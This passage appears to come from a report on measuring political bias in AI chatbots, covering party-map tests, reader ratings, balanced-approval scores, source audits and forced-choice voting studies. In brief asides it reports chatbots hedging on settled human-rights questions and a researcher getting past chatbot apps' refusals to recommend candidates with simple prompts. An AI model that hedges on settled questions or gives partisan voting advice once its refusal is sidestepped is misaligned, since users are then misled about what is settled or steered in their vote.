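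In February and March 2026, researchers led by Stephanie Brandl at the University of Copenhagen tested models on two dimensions, economic left–right and libertarian–authoritarian. They asked models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests of 2022 and 2026. The university's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* reports that every model was at or left of the centre, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

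Brandl and her colleagues then created hypothetical voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put any of three right-of-centre parties first (the Conservatives, Venstre and the Denmark Democrats). A chatbot's own answers are therefore a poor guide to the advice it gives. No one could have predicted the Liberal Alliance recommendations from the map alone, because the party is far from the Social Democrats on economics.

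An audit of such advice also needs a baseline other than equal numbers of recommendations for every party, because more voters agree with some parties than with others. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) compared a chatbot's advice to German voters with a standard formula that measures how close each party is to a voter and gives more weight to the issues the voter cares about. The chatbot suggested the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever suggested Die Linke or the BSW, which split from Die Linke. Advice can be unfair to some parties in this way and still be useful to most voters. Most voters, especially those with little education or interest in politics, would have ended up with a party closer to their views by following the chatbot.

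Parties can also be located without questionnaires. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) had models vote on real parliamentary motions and placed the models on a map that political scientists use for parties. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) used politicians' posts on X. Its benchmark, WorldPOLL, contains 4,600 posts from 23 countries, with 100 from each country's ruling bloc and 100 from its opposition. Models respond to every post in seven formats, including multiple-choice questions and a reply to the politician. A stance counts only if it is reasonably stable across the formats.

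OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna supported 4 percent of the posts from Russia's ruling bloc and opposed 17 percent, compared with 42 and 2 percent for the Russian opposition. The other 79 of the ruling bloc's 100 posts drew neither stable support nor stable opposition, so Luna's lean against the bloc is based on only 21 posts. Most models also favoured posts by US Democrats over posts by Republicans. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never opposed any bloc, which looks more like a general tendency to agree than a political view.

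The benchmark measures a difference between two blocs without establishing that the difference should be zero. Luna opposed aggression in Ukraine and political repression, among other things, in the Russian posts, and it would be odd to expect it to support both blocs equally. Osman and colleagues caution that the results don't show a general allegiance to any group.

Results also vary with the method. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) put most models near the Swedish political centre on writing tasks, with Grok as the exception. In Switzerland, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that the models' political lean depends on the instrument used to measure it.

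### Slant as readers see it

The American political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had readers judge the chatbots' text instead of using questionnaires. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that they asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions on topics such as the death penalty, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 evaluations, comparing answers head to head without knowing which model had written them.

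A model's score is an average of these judgements. If "leans Democratic" counts as −1, "leans Republican" as +1 and "neither" as 0, an answer that 45 percent of readers call Democratic and 15 percent call Republican scores −0.30. An answer that half the readers call Democratic and the other half Republican scores zero, the same as one that everybody finds neutral. So an auditor should publish the split as well as the average.

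For 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans saw a stronger one. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which readers couldn't reliably tell from neutral. xAI, which makes Grok, had the second-strongest perceived slant, despite marketing that suggested otherwise. In a later round, on models released by late summer 2025, readers rated Grok the most left-leaning of all.

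Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. Readers found the resulting answers less slanted and of higher quality, and were more willing to use a model that produced them. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty, for example, included strong arguments from both sides and a statement that the states remain divided. Some of the slant therefore seems easy to remove, at least from answers to short questions on disputed values.

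### Approval from both sides

Readers can find an answer, such as a refusal, free of slant but useless. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, therefore proposed a stricter definition, which he calls maximum equal approval, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on both sides.

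Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a test in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They first discard any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. They then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. An answer with 40 percent approval from each side therefore loses to one with 65 percent from each, although neither has a gap.

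They took 200 questions on 20 issues from Reddit and collected ratings from 7,434 Americans, who had first stated their own position on each issue. The readers didn't know which model had written an answer or what instructions it had followed. Besides the models' ordinary answers, they rated texts that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote to order, some arguing for one side and some giving each side a short paragraph. These are the average approval scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

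| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two-paragraph answers did about equally well with both sides, so GPT's ordinary answers must have done 0.12 worse with conservatives because of something in those answers, not because conservatives dislike AI text in general. Grok's ordinary answers were as evenly received as the two-paragraph ones but less popular with both sides, which is why the definition requires more than equal popularity.

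### Whether the public should set the standard

In *AI's Political Architecture*, an article in his newsletter Free Systems, Hall defends a public standard on grounds of legitimacy. People can agree on all the facts about the death penalty and still disagree about it, because they care about different things. No expert can work out the right middle position, yet somebody has to decide how the chatbot answers. Hall doesn't want governments or a few technology executives to impose their worldview, and he doubts that the public will trust companies that grade themselves. A standard based on users' judgement at least has a claim to their consent. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality can only be approximated. This doesn't undermine Hall's argument, which depends on opponents being able to accept the standard, not on the standard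 being neutral from every point of view.

Legitimacy is a good reason to measure balance against public opinion, but auditors still have to choose which public to ask. Tax-funded health care for everyone is an ordinary position in Denmark and a left-wing one in the United States. If a chatbot gives the same answer in both countries, at least one audit will find a slant. Auditors can use a separate reference for each country, as WorldPOLL does, but then a company that wants good scores everywhere has to make its chatbot answer differently from country to country. That is easier to defend when the chatbot describes the local debate than when it takes a position in it.

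A majority can also be wrong. For much of the twentieth century, most Americans disapproved of marriage between Black and white people, and a chatbot that matched the polls would have disapproved too. Stray and colleagues avoid part of this problem by leaving out questions of fact. They ask whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. Their measure also gives both sides equal weight whatever their size, so a majority can't outvote a minority. But Americans are closely divided on the 20 issues it covers. On a question that splits 95 to 5, equal weight would give the 5 percent as much say as the other 95. As with paired prompts, the auditor still has to decide what counts as a side.

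A more basic objection to polls and party maps is that a chatbot has no vote and no need for a political position. *Balra húznak az AI-modellek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, reports that nearly 20 models took part in a mock election for the German state of Saxony-Anhalt. The Greens won with 39.5 percent, and the AfD, which won the real election in September, got no seats. It isn't obvious what developers should do about this. Making the models back the AfD as often as voters did would not help anyone understand the election. Someone who asks for voting advice needs a party that fits their own views. That requires a separate test, which the civil-liberties group Liberties says ChatGPT and Gemini failed during the 2026 Hungarian campaign. The best defence of opinion matching is Santurkar and colleagues' modest claim that it can show auditors where to look. A mismatch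 becomes a problem for users if it also appears in the answers they get.

Reader ratings avoid this objection because readers judge the text itself, but partisans may see neutral text as hostile. Some evidence supports this. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the two-paragraph answer than for an answer that took their side, and on police funding, liberals' approval was 14 percent lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to readers who disapproved of any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

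Such readers seem to be a minority, however. Averaged over all issues, the loss was under 10 percent on both sides. When the survey asked whether an answer was fair, rather than whether the reader approved of it, the loss was at most 2 percent. Auditors should probably ask about fairness, since people can find an answer fair without liking it. Hostility also cannot explain the results of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. If partisans saw every text as biased against them, Democrats would have reported a right-wing slant, but most of the slant they saw favoured their own side.

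### When the reference moves

A monthly audit has to deal with changes in public opinion as well as in the chatbot. In the gun-law example, the model that always picked option 2 matched the public at 0.70. If the public's answers shift to 10, 25, 35 and 30 percent, the distance grows to 0.1 + 0.35 + 0.6 = 1.05 and the match falls to 0.65. A chart of the chatbot's monthly scores would show a decline even though its answers hadn't changed.

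Parties' positions also change over time. The Danish study used statements from two elections, and a position that was central in 2022 may not be central now. WorldPOLL's posts run from January 2023 to April 2026. The US presidency changed hands during that period, so the Republicans it labels "ruling" wrote some of their posts in opposition. These labels will need updating after the next change of government, even if the models don't change.

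Readers can change their minds about a chatbot for reasons unrelated to its answers. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to see it as biased. A few weeks of news about "woke AI" could have the same effect. Hiding the model's name from readers helps, but it can't correct for changes in how they feel about chatbots in general or which phrases they associate with a party.

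The remedy is to keep the old answers and score them again. With polls and party maps, this takes little work. The auditor scores each month's answers against a fixed reference to see whether the chatbot has changed, and against the latest reference to see where it stands now. With reader ratings, each new panel has to judge some of last year's answers as well as the new ones. Suppose a chatbot's average slant goes from −0.30 to −0.20 in a year, an apparent improvement of 0.10. If the new panel rates last year's answers at −0.22, then 0.08 of the improvement came from the change of panel and only 0.02 from the chatbot.

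Nobody can make that correction for Grok. Readers rated it the most left-leaning model in 2025, but in the 2026 study by Stray and colleagues, both sides approved of its answers almost equally. xAI had released a new version in between, but the questions, readers and rating scale also differed. Hall told Harrison that repeating the full reader survey often enough to follow such changes is too expensive for now.

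## The case for putting accuracy before balance

A chatbot can treat both sides alike, keep a neutral tone and win equal approval from Democrats and Republicans, and still get the facts wrong. Some researchers therefore want auditors to check whether answers are true and well sourced before checking whether they favour a side. They argue that giving two positions equal space misleads readers when the evidence for one is stronger.

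### False balance

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether childhood vaccines cause autism. Large studies have repeatedly found no link, so the chatbot should say no and explain how researchers know. If it instead gave one paragraph to the experts who see no link and one to the critics who remain worried, every sentence could be true, but the reader would think the question is open. This is false balance, which means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as about equally credible. Phan and colleagues include it in their judge's list of manipulation techniques, as a bias toward the fringe view.

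Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether schools should turn away unvaccinated children. Evidence about how measles spreads is relevant but can't settle the question, because people disagree about how much authority parents should have when other children are at risk. A fair answer needs to present both sides, since a flat yes or no would be slanted.

The models that researchers have tested mostly keep affirming settled science when users doubt it. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) collected 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution from three small open models, and varied how sceptical the user sounded. None of the models responded to scepticism with false balance. On climate, Llama-3.1-8B used phrases asserting the consensus about three times as often with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one. But it rebutted vaccine myths less firmly when the user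 was sceptical, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a model that is firm on one topic will be firm on another. These models are old and far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, and counting phrases is a crude way to measure what an answer conveys.

Models can also hedge on moral questions that hardly anyone disputes. Fisher and colleagues wrote 48 questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and wanted plain answers to them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead surveyed several viewpoints on 69 percent of the questions, and GPT-4o did so on 35 percent. Both models date from 2024.

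### Sorting the questions

An auditor who wants firm answers to some questions and balanced answers to others has to sort the questions, preferably before seeing any answers. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, registered a target for each political topic in advance, on a scale from 0 to 10. The target for abortion and Catalan independence was anything from 4 to 6. The target was 10 for climate change, based on the reports of the UN's climate panel, and for the condemnation of Nazism, based on the Nuremberg judgments and the Genocide Convention. Five of the six AI systems held firm on both settled topics whatever the user's views. Grok did not, and gave the most ground to climate sceptics.

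Even these targets involve judgement. The 10 for climate change stands for the view that warming is human-caused and serious. Human causation is a finding, but "serious" is partly a judgement about which losses matter. On Catalonia, Timoneda counted "resolve it within the constitutional framework" as leaning toward Spain, although many Spaniards would call it neutral.

Users' questions are harder to sort than those an auditor writes. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) had two people label real prompts from chat logs by what the user wanted. They scored 0.97 out of 1 on requests for writing help, but only 0.40 on requests for information and 0.27 on requests for an opinion. Chalkidis treated every question about ethics or the future as a request for an opinion. That rule is easy to apply, but it puts a request for a forecast, such as "Will this law raise the deficit?", in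 the same category as a moral question, such as "Is this law just?"

Sorting the claims inside a question probably works better than sorting the question itself. The auditor lists the claims a good answer would have to make and asks what would settle each one. If an official record or a scientific assessment settles a claim, the auditor writes down the correct answer, the reference and the date. If qualified researchers read the same data differently, a good answer gives the range of estimates and explains the disagreement. If people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the claim, it is about values, and a test of balance applies only to claims of this kind.

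The question "How have the tariffs affected the country?" has several parts. The customs revenue is on record. Economists have to estimate how much of the cost foreign exporters absorbed, and their estimates may differ. Whether more steel jobs justify more expensive cars is a question of values. The auditor should grade these parts separately, because a single score could let a chatbot make up for a wrong revenue figure with an even-handed tone.

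### Truthfulness and a measured lean

Metaxa and Engler warn that making models "unbiased" could make them less truthful, and they mention research in which optimizing for truthfulness produced a left lean. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with this result.

Fulay and colleagues trained reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning, to score true statements above false ones. Reward models usually learn from people's preferences between answers instead. The researchers used three sizes of model and four collections of facts, covering school science, Wikipedia entries, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge, which gave twelve combinations. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning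 statement on the same topic. In eleven of the twelve combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

The collections contained hardly any political content, and Fulay and colleagues removed what they found. They also checked whether the models had merely learned a style. For example, if false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more negations, a model could confuse the two. A much simpler model that used only short runs of words reproduced the lean for the everyday facts but not for the other three collections. Fulay and colleagues did not determine what caused the lean.

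One reading is that the data or the models were biased. Each model was trained on ordinary text before it was given the facts, and may have learned to associate the style of encyclopaedias and textbooks with left-leaning positions. The other reading is that false claims are unevenly spread. Metaxa and Engler say that misinformation is more pervasive in right-aligned political discourse. If so, a model that avoids falsehoods will reject more of what the right says and will appear to lean left on a test of balance. An institution that demands both truth-seeking and neutrality, as the US government does, may then have to choose between them.

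In this experiment, the results by topic favour the first reading. If false claims explained the lean, it should have been unusually large on climate change, where one side's claims most often contradict the science. Instead, the models trained on facts leaned left much more strongly on labour unions than on climate, even though science doesn't establish whether unions are good for the country. The models also preferred right-leaning statements on the death penalty.

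Auditors can run a similar check on a current chatbot by measuring its lean on value questions alone. If it leans left only because it rejects false claims, it should show no lean on questions about abortion or the proper level of taxation. Readers in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall judged answers to policy questions of this sort, so truthfulness probably doesn't explain all the slant they saw.

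The same puzzle arises with the sources chatbots cite. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), 85.2 percent of the news sources cited by OpenAI's models were centrist, 14.5 percent left-leaning and 0.3 percent right-leaning, and most were of high quality. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that GPT models with web search tended to cite left-leaning sources with high reliability ratings. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found the same lean in traditional search engines. If the companies that rate outlets' reliability are fair, a chatbot that picks reliable outlets will cite few right-leaning ones, but if those companies underrate conservative outlets, the chatbot will reproduce their bias.

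### Whether a neutral centre exists

Another argument for accuracy is that auditors can't measure distance from a neutral centre, because there isn't one. Fisher and colleagues point out that moderate views are a political position too, and that staying silent favours whichever side is stronger. Even the wish to give every side a hearing depends on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares.

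*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) traces the problem to the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects. He argued that the three couldn't all be achieved together and gave up on neutral effects. A chatbot with neutral effects would leave the balance of opinion among its users unchanged. Stray and colleagues note that a chatbot designed never to persuade anyone would have to hide the facts most likely to change people's minds. In their view, if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade people.

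Fisher and colleagues propose approximating neutrality and describe eight ways to do it. A chatbot can refuse a question, give a related answer that avoids the point, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label the answer as one-sided. Its developer can make it treat all users alike, make it mirror each user's politics, or publish its leanings. The eighth way is to offer the public many chatbots with different leanings. Some of these methods conflict. A chatbot that mirrors its users' politics will fail a test of whether it treats them alike, so an auditor has to state which kind of neutrality the test measures.

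Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that shows a system's leanings on several dimensions, with separate labels for different countries and languages. Producing these labels would still require measuring the leanings first.

The argument against a neutral centre is sound, and it counts against any score that claims to measure distance from a true midpoint. It does not apply to paired prompts, because they need no centre.

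Another response is to inspect the sources. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* (rsokolsnyder, 2026), a blog post about a study of ChatGPT's web search, defines neutrality as accurate information from sources that the reader can see. The researchers asked ChatGPT about leading politicians in the United States, Britain and elsewhere in Europe. They recorded the search queries it wrote and the pages it returned, and asked it to rate those pages. ChatGPT often opened Wikipedia but rarely cited it, so a reader who checked only the citations would have missed a source that may have shaped the answer. ChatGPT also usually rated Wikipedia untrustworthy. The queries and pages are better evidence than the ratings, because a model's rating of a source may have little to do with how it chose that source.

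### Two audits of accuracy and sources

In September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published a source audit in *Politico* (details in Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites*, 2026). They gave seven chatbots election prompts and checked the answers for citations of twelve partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. One, The Alaska Navigator, belongs to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. Of the 168 answers, 48.2 percent cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer labeled a site it cited as partisan.

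The missing disclosure is the firmest result. The 48.2 percent applies to prompts that involved these twelve sites, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary election answers cite them. The ranking of the chatbots is also rough, because each gave only 24 answers. Claude cited partisan sites in 12 of its answers and Gemini in 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of all answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent, but NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had been publishing much more often, so the chatbots may have cited them more because there was more to cite.

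NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a remedy for the problem it reported, a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. That interest is a reason to look closely at how it chose the prompts and sites, but it matters less for the count of disclosures, which anyone with the answers could repeat. NPR's reporting supports part of the finding. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) found that ChatGPT's answers drew on such sites in key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

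A much larger audit, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, appeared in May 2026 and covered about 12,500 answers from four chatbots to 3,136 prompts. A bipartisan group that included former Cabinet officials, economists and journalists defined good answers, and Forum AI adjusted its model graders until they agreed with the experts 86 percent of the time. About 30 percent of the answers contained a factual error, nearly a quarter failed on neutrality, and 15 percent cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Claude, for instance, cited China's *Global Times* when asked what form of government the United States has.

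| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error (Forum AI) | Direction of neutrality failures (Forum AI) | Answers citing a partisan "local" site (NewsGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | Left 16 times as often as right | 71% |
| Gemini | 25% | Left 5 times as often as right | 42% |
| Claude | 41% | Left 13 times as often as right | 50% |
| Grok | 43% | Right 4 times as often as left | 29% |

The two audits used different questions and took place months apart, but even within Forum AI's results, a chatbot's accuracy is a poor guide to its lean. Claude and Grok made errors about equally often but leaned in opposite directions, while ChatGPT made the fewest errors and had the most lopsided failures. Good sources didn't guarantee accuracy either, since Claude had the best average score for source quality but made errors about as often as Grok.

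Forum AI's headline figure is that 90 percent of answers about the midterms were flawed, but this doesn't mean that 90 percent were false. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error, so at least 54 percent must have failed on neutrality or sources alone.

Error rates also depend on how much a chatbot writes. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions from same-day BBC news, and the best answered more than 90 percent correctly in multiple-choice form. A long answer has many more chances to be wrong than a multiple-choice selection. If each claim has a 98 percent chance of being correct, and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims will contain at least one error about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Auditors should report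 errors per claim as well as per answer, or they will reward chatbots for saying less.

### Slant among true facts

People who want balance reply that a chatbot still has to choose which true facts to include. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this choice in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*. They gave models 1,907 questions, each with three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. They had first split reference answers based on each article into single facts and marked a fact as slanted if only one side reported it and including it could sway readers.

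Lai and colleagues then calculated how many of the available unslanted facts each answer covered, and what share of the answer's own facts was slanted. An answer with 20 facts, 2 of them slanted, has a bias ratio of 0.10. The eight models' average ratios ranged from 0.08 to 0.12, and newer or larger models did no better overall. A short instruction to be neutral lowered the ratio for one model, Qwen2-7B, from 0.10 to 0.07. But its coverage of unslanted facts also fell, from 54 to 43 percent, so much of the improvement came from leaving facts out.

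This is good evidence that models pass on selective framing from their sources, but it doesn't show that they favour a party. The differences between left, centre and right were small and could be due to chance. The human annotators also agreed only moderately about which facts were slanted, so an auditor who checks the selection of facts faces the same disputes about balance.

Somebody also has to decide which facts are settled. Stray and colleagues compare this to the work of Wikipedia's editors, who must decide which views are too fringe to include. The problem is harder for chatbots because users can ask about anything. What counts as settled can also change, since new evidence can reopen a question and a technical finding can become a party slogan.

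An auditor can't avoid these decisions but can make them easy to challenge, for example by publishing the sorted list with its references, inviting objections from both parties before the test, and reporting the results with and without the disputed items. If removing those items hardly changes a chatbot's error rate but halves its measured lean, the lean depends heavily on how the auditor sorted them.

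## Whether a score describes the chatbot or the question format

A chatbot's measured lean can also depend on the form of the question. Between June and October 2026, three audits tested models from some of the same companies. OpenAI's model argued mostly for the left in the first audit, wrote mostly neutral text in the second, and picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time in the third. All three results could be correct, because the auditors asked for different things and scored the answers differently.

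### Three audits of 2026

In June, the Washington Post put political questions to six models and sorted each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) gives the results for four of the models:

| Model | Only left | Both sides | Only right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
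| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The other two were DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 70 percent of its answers exclusively left-leaning, and Arya, with 50 percent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Arya comes from the right-wing platform Gab, which advertises it as conservative.

The test was small. GPT-5.5 gave only one exclusively right-leaning answer, which the table reports as 3 percent, so each model must have answered about 30 questions. Claude's 43 percent and Grok's 40 percent therefore differ by one answer. GPT-5.5 gave roughly 24 left-only answers and Gemini gave 2, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

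The scoring doesn't account for proportion, so an answer with four arguments for taxing the wealthy and one against counts as "both sides", just like an evenly split one. Giving both sides isn't always better. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model that avoids false balance would lose marks on those questions.

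The second audit, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), was led from Chalmers University of Technology and tested how models help with writing. The researchers took 97 policy proposals from three Swedish voting-advice applications, added 10 of their own, and combined each with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a letter to a politician or a social media caption. Each combination had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. Six models received 24,717 prompts each, or 148,302 in total, all in Swedish. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated each text on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con" or marked it as a refusal.

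With neutral prompts, most of GPT's texts were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with 31 for Claude and only 9 for Grok. On 50 proposals, most of Grok's texts gave only the arguments in favour. This doesn't show that Grok leans left or right, because the list includes both a wealth tax and tax cuts. Its lean shows in which proposals it supported most. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), Grok averaged 1.40 on prison sentences for children, and the other five models averaged 0.63. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok averaged 1.92 and the others 0.79.

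The prompts meant to be neutral may have favored the proposals. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example of a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and anyone who wrote that essay as asked would argue for the euro. This probably helps explain why no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals, including those to leave the EU and allow nuclear weapons on Swedish soil. The researchers warn against reading the results as general political support. They planned to have two people check 540 of the grader's decisions, but hadn't finished when they published.

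The third audit used forced-choice questions, which make the model pick one of the available options. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, ran it on October 21, two weeks before the midterms. It used the API, with web search on, to ask GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. The prompt required one name and included the line "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026) reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers and Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent.

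These percentages leave out refusals. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, went through Convovo's public data, in which each model had answered three times per race. His figures give this breakdown:

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Anyone else | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

GPT named a Democrat in 75 percent of all its answers, and Grok named a Republican in 66 percent of its answers. Both models refused more than a fifth of the requests, even when explicitly told not to hedge.

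The local electorate had only a small influence on which candidate the chatbots picked. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, because it used a developer interface and a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation. Both companies' consumer apps did refuse the same question. Parikh said he later got around the refusals with simple prompts, and that the apps' recommendations then largely matched his earlier results.

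### Where the differences come from

Differences between models may explain some of the disagreement, since each audit tested a different OpenAI model. They can't explain all of it, because the first two audits both tested Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. 70 percent of DeepSeek's answers to the Post were left-only, but in Sweden its texts were no closer to any one party than would be expected by chance.

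The score also depends on the country. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a US study with a similar design in which every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. In Sweden, all six models were nearest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant.

The closeness measure also makes neutral models hard to place. A party's position on a proposal was −2, −1, 1 or 2, never 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every proposal would be at 0, so it would be 1 away from a party with mild positions and 2 away from a party with strong ones, whichever side they were on. For a model as neutral as GPT, the nearest party may simply be the most moderate one.

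The task probably matters most. The Swedish data show this within a single model. On the proposal to introduce a third legal gender, Grok received the same proposal 77 times in neutral form, each time with a different writing task. It wrote 11 texts purely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 purely against, and refused 3 times. The average is

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

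which looks like mild opposition. An auditor who had used only one of the 77 tasks could have reported anything from full support to full opposition. Some of that spread may be errors by the grader, but Grok is not unusual here. On roughly half of the proposals, Claude's texts didn't fall mostly into any one category either.

A forced choice removes this variety and can make a small lean look large. Suppose a model rates the Democrat at 51 out of 100 and the Republican at 49 in every race. If it must name the better candidate, it names the Democrat every time, and the audit records 100 percent. A model that rates them 90 and 10 gets the same result. GPT's 97 percent therefore shows that its lean is consistent across races, but not how strong it is.

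### Forced and free answers

Two years earlier, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) had warned about forced choices in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They examined the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". The quiz offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. It places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Ten of twelve earlier papers that gave the quiz to language models used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

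Röttger and colleagues gave the quiz to ten models without that instruction. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. The most compliant model, a small one from Mistral, picked an option for about three quarters of the statements. The researchers then read 100 answers in which the model hadn't picked an option. The model argued for both sides in 63 percent of them and refused in only 6 percent. Earlier papers had made such models pick an option and then reported their choices as the models' politics.

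Whether the models answered also depended on how the prompt pressured them. Röttger and colleagues tried four versions, ranging from a plain instruction to answer only with the label to a claim that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The Llama models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt included threats, and the GPT-4 models rarely complied with any version.

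Even harmless changes of wording moved the results. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the statements and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to state its opinion. These points are about 3.0 apart, which is farther than Joe Biden is from Donald Trump on the quiz's own 2020 map. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. It stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant every time, but how far it leaned varied. The answers changed again when the models could respond in open text.

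Some researchers still defend the quiz. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that fixed options lose detail but says they allow consistent comparisons across many models, and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different tests. This is a reasonable defence of ranking models on one quiz, since every model faces the same distortion, but a less convincing reason to expect the same ranking when people ask for an essay or advice on a referendum. The tests the paper relies on are also mostly questionnaires, which may share the same faults.

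The models that Röttger and colleagues tested are long out of date, but their advice is less dated. They recommend that auditors test what users of a particular application are likely to do, vary the wording, and limit their conclusions to that use.

### A questionnaire and 48 referenda

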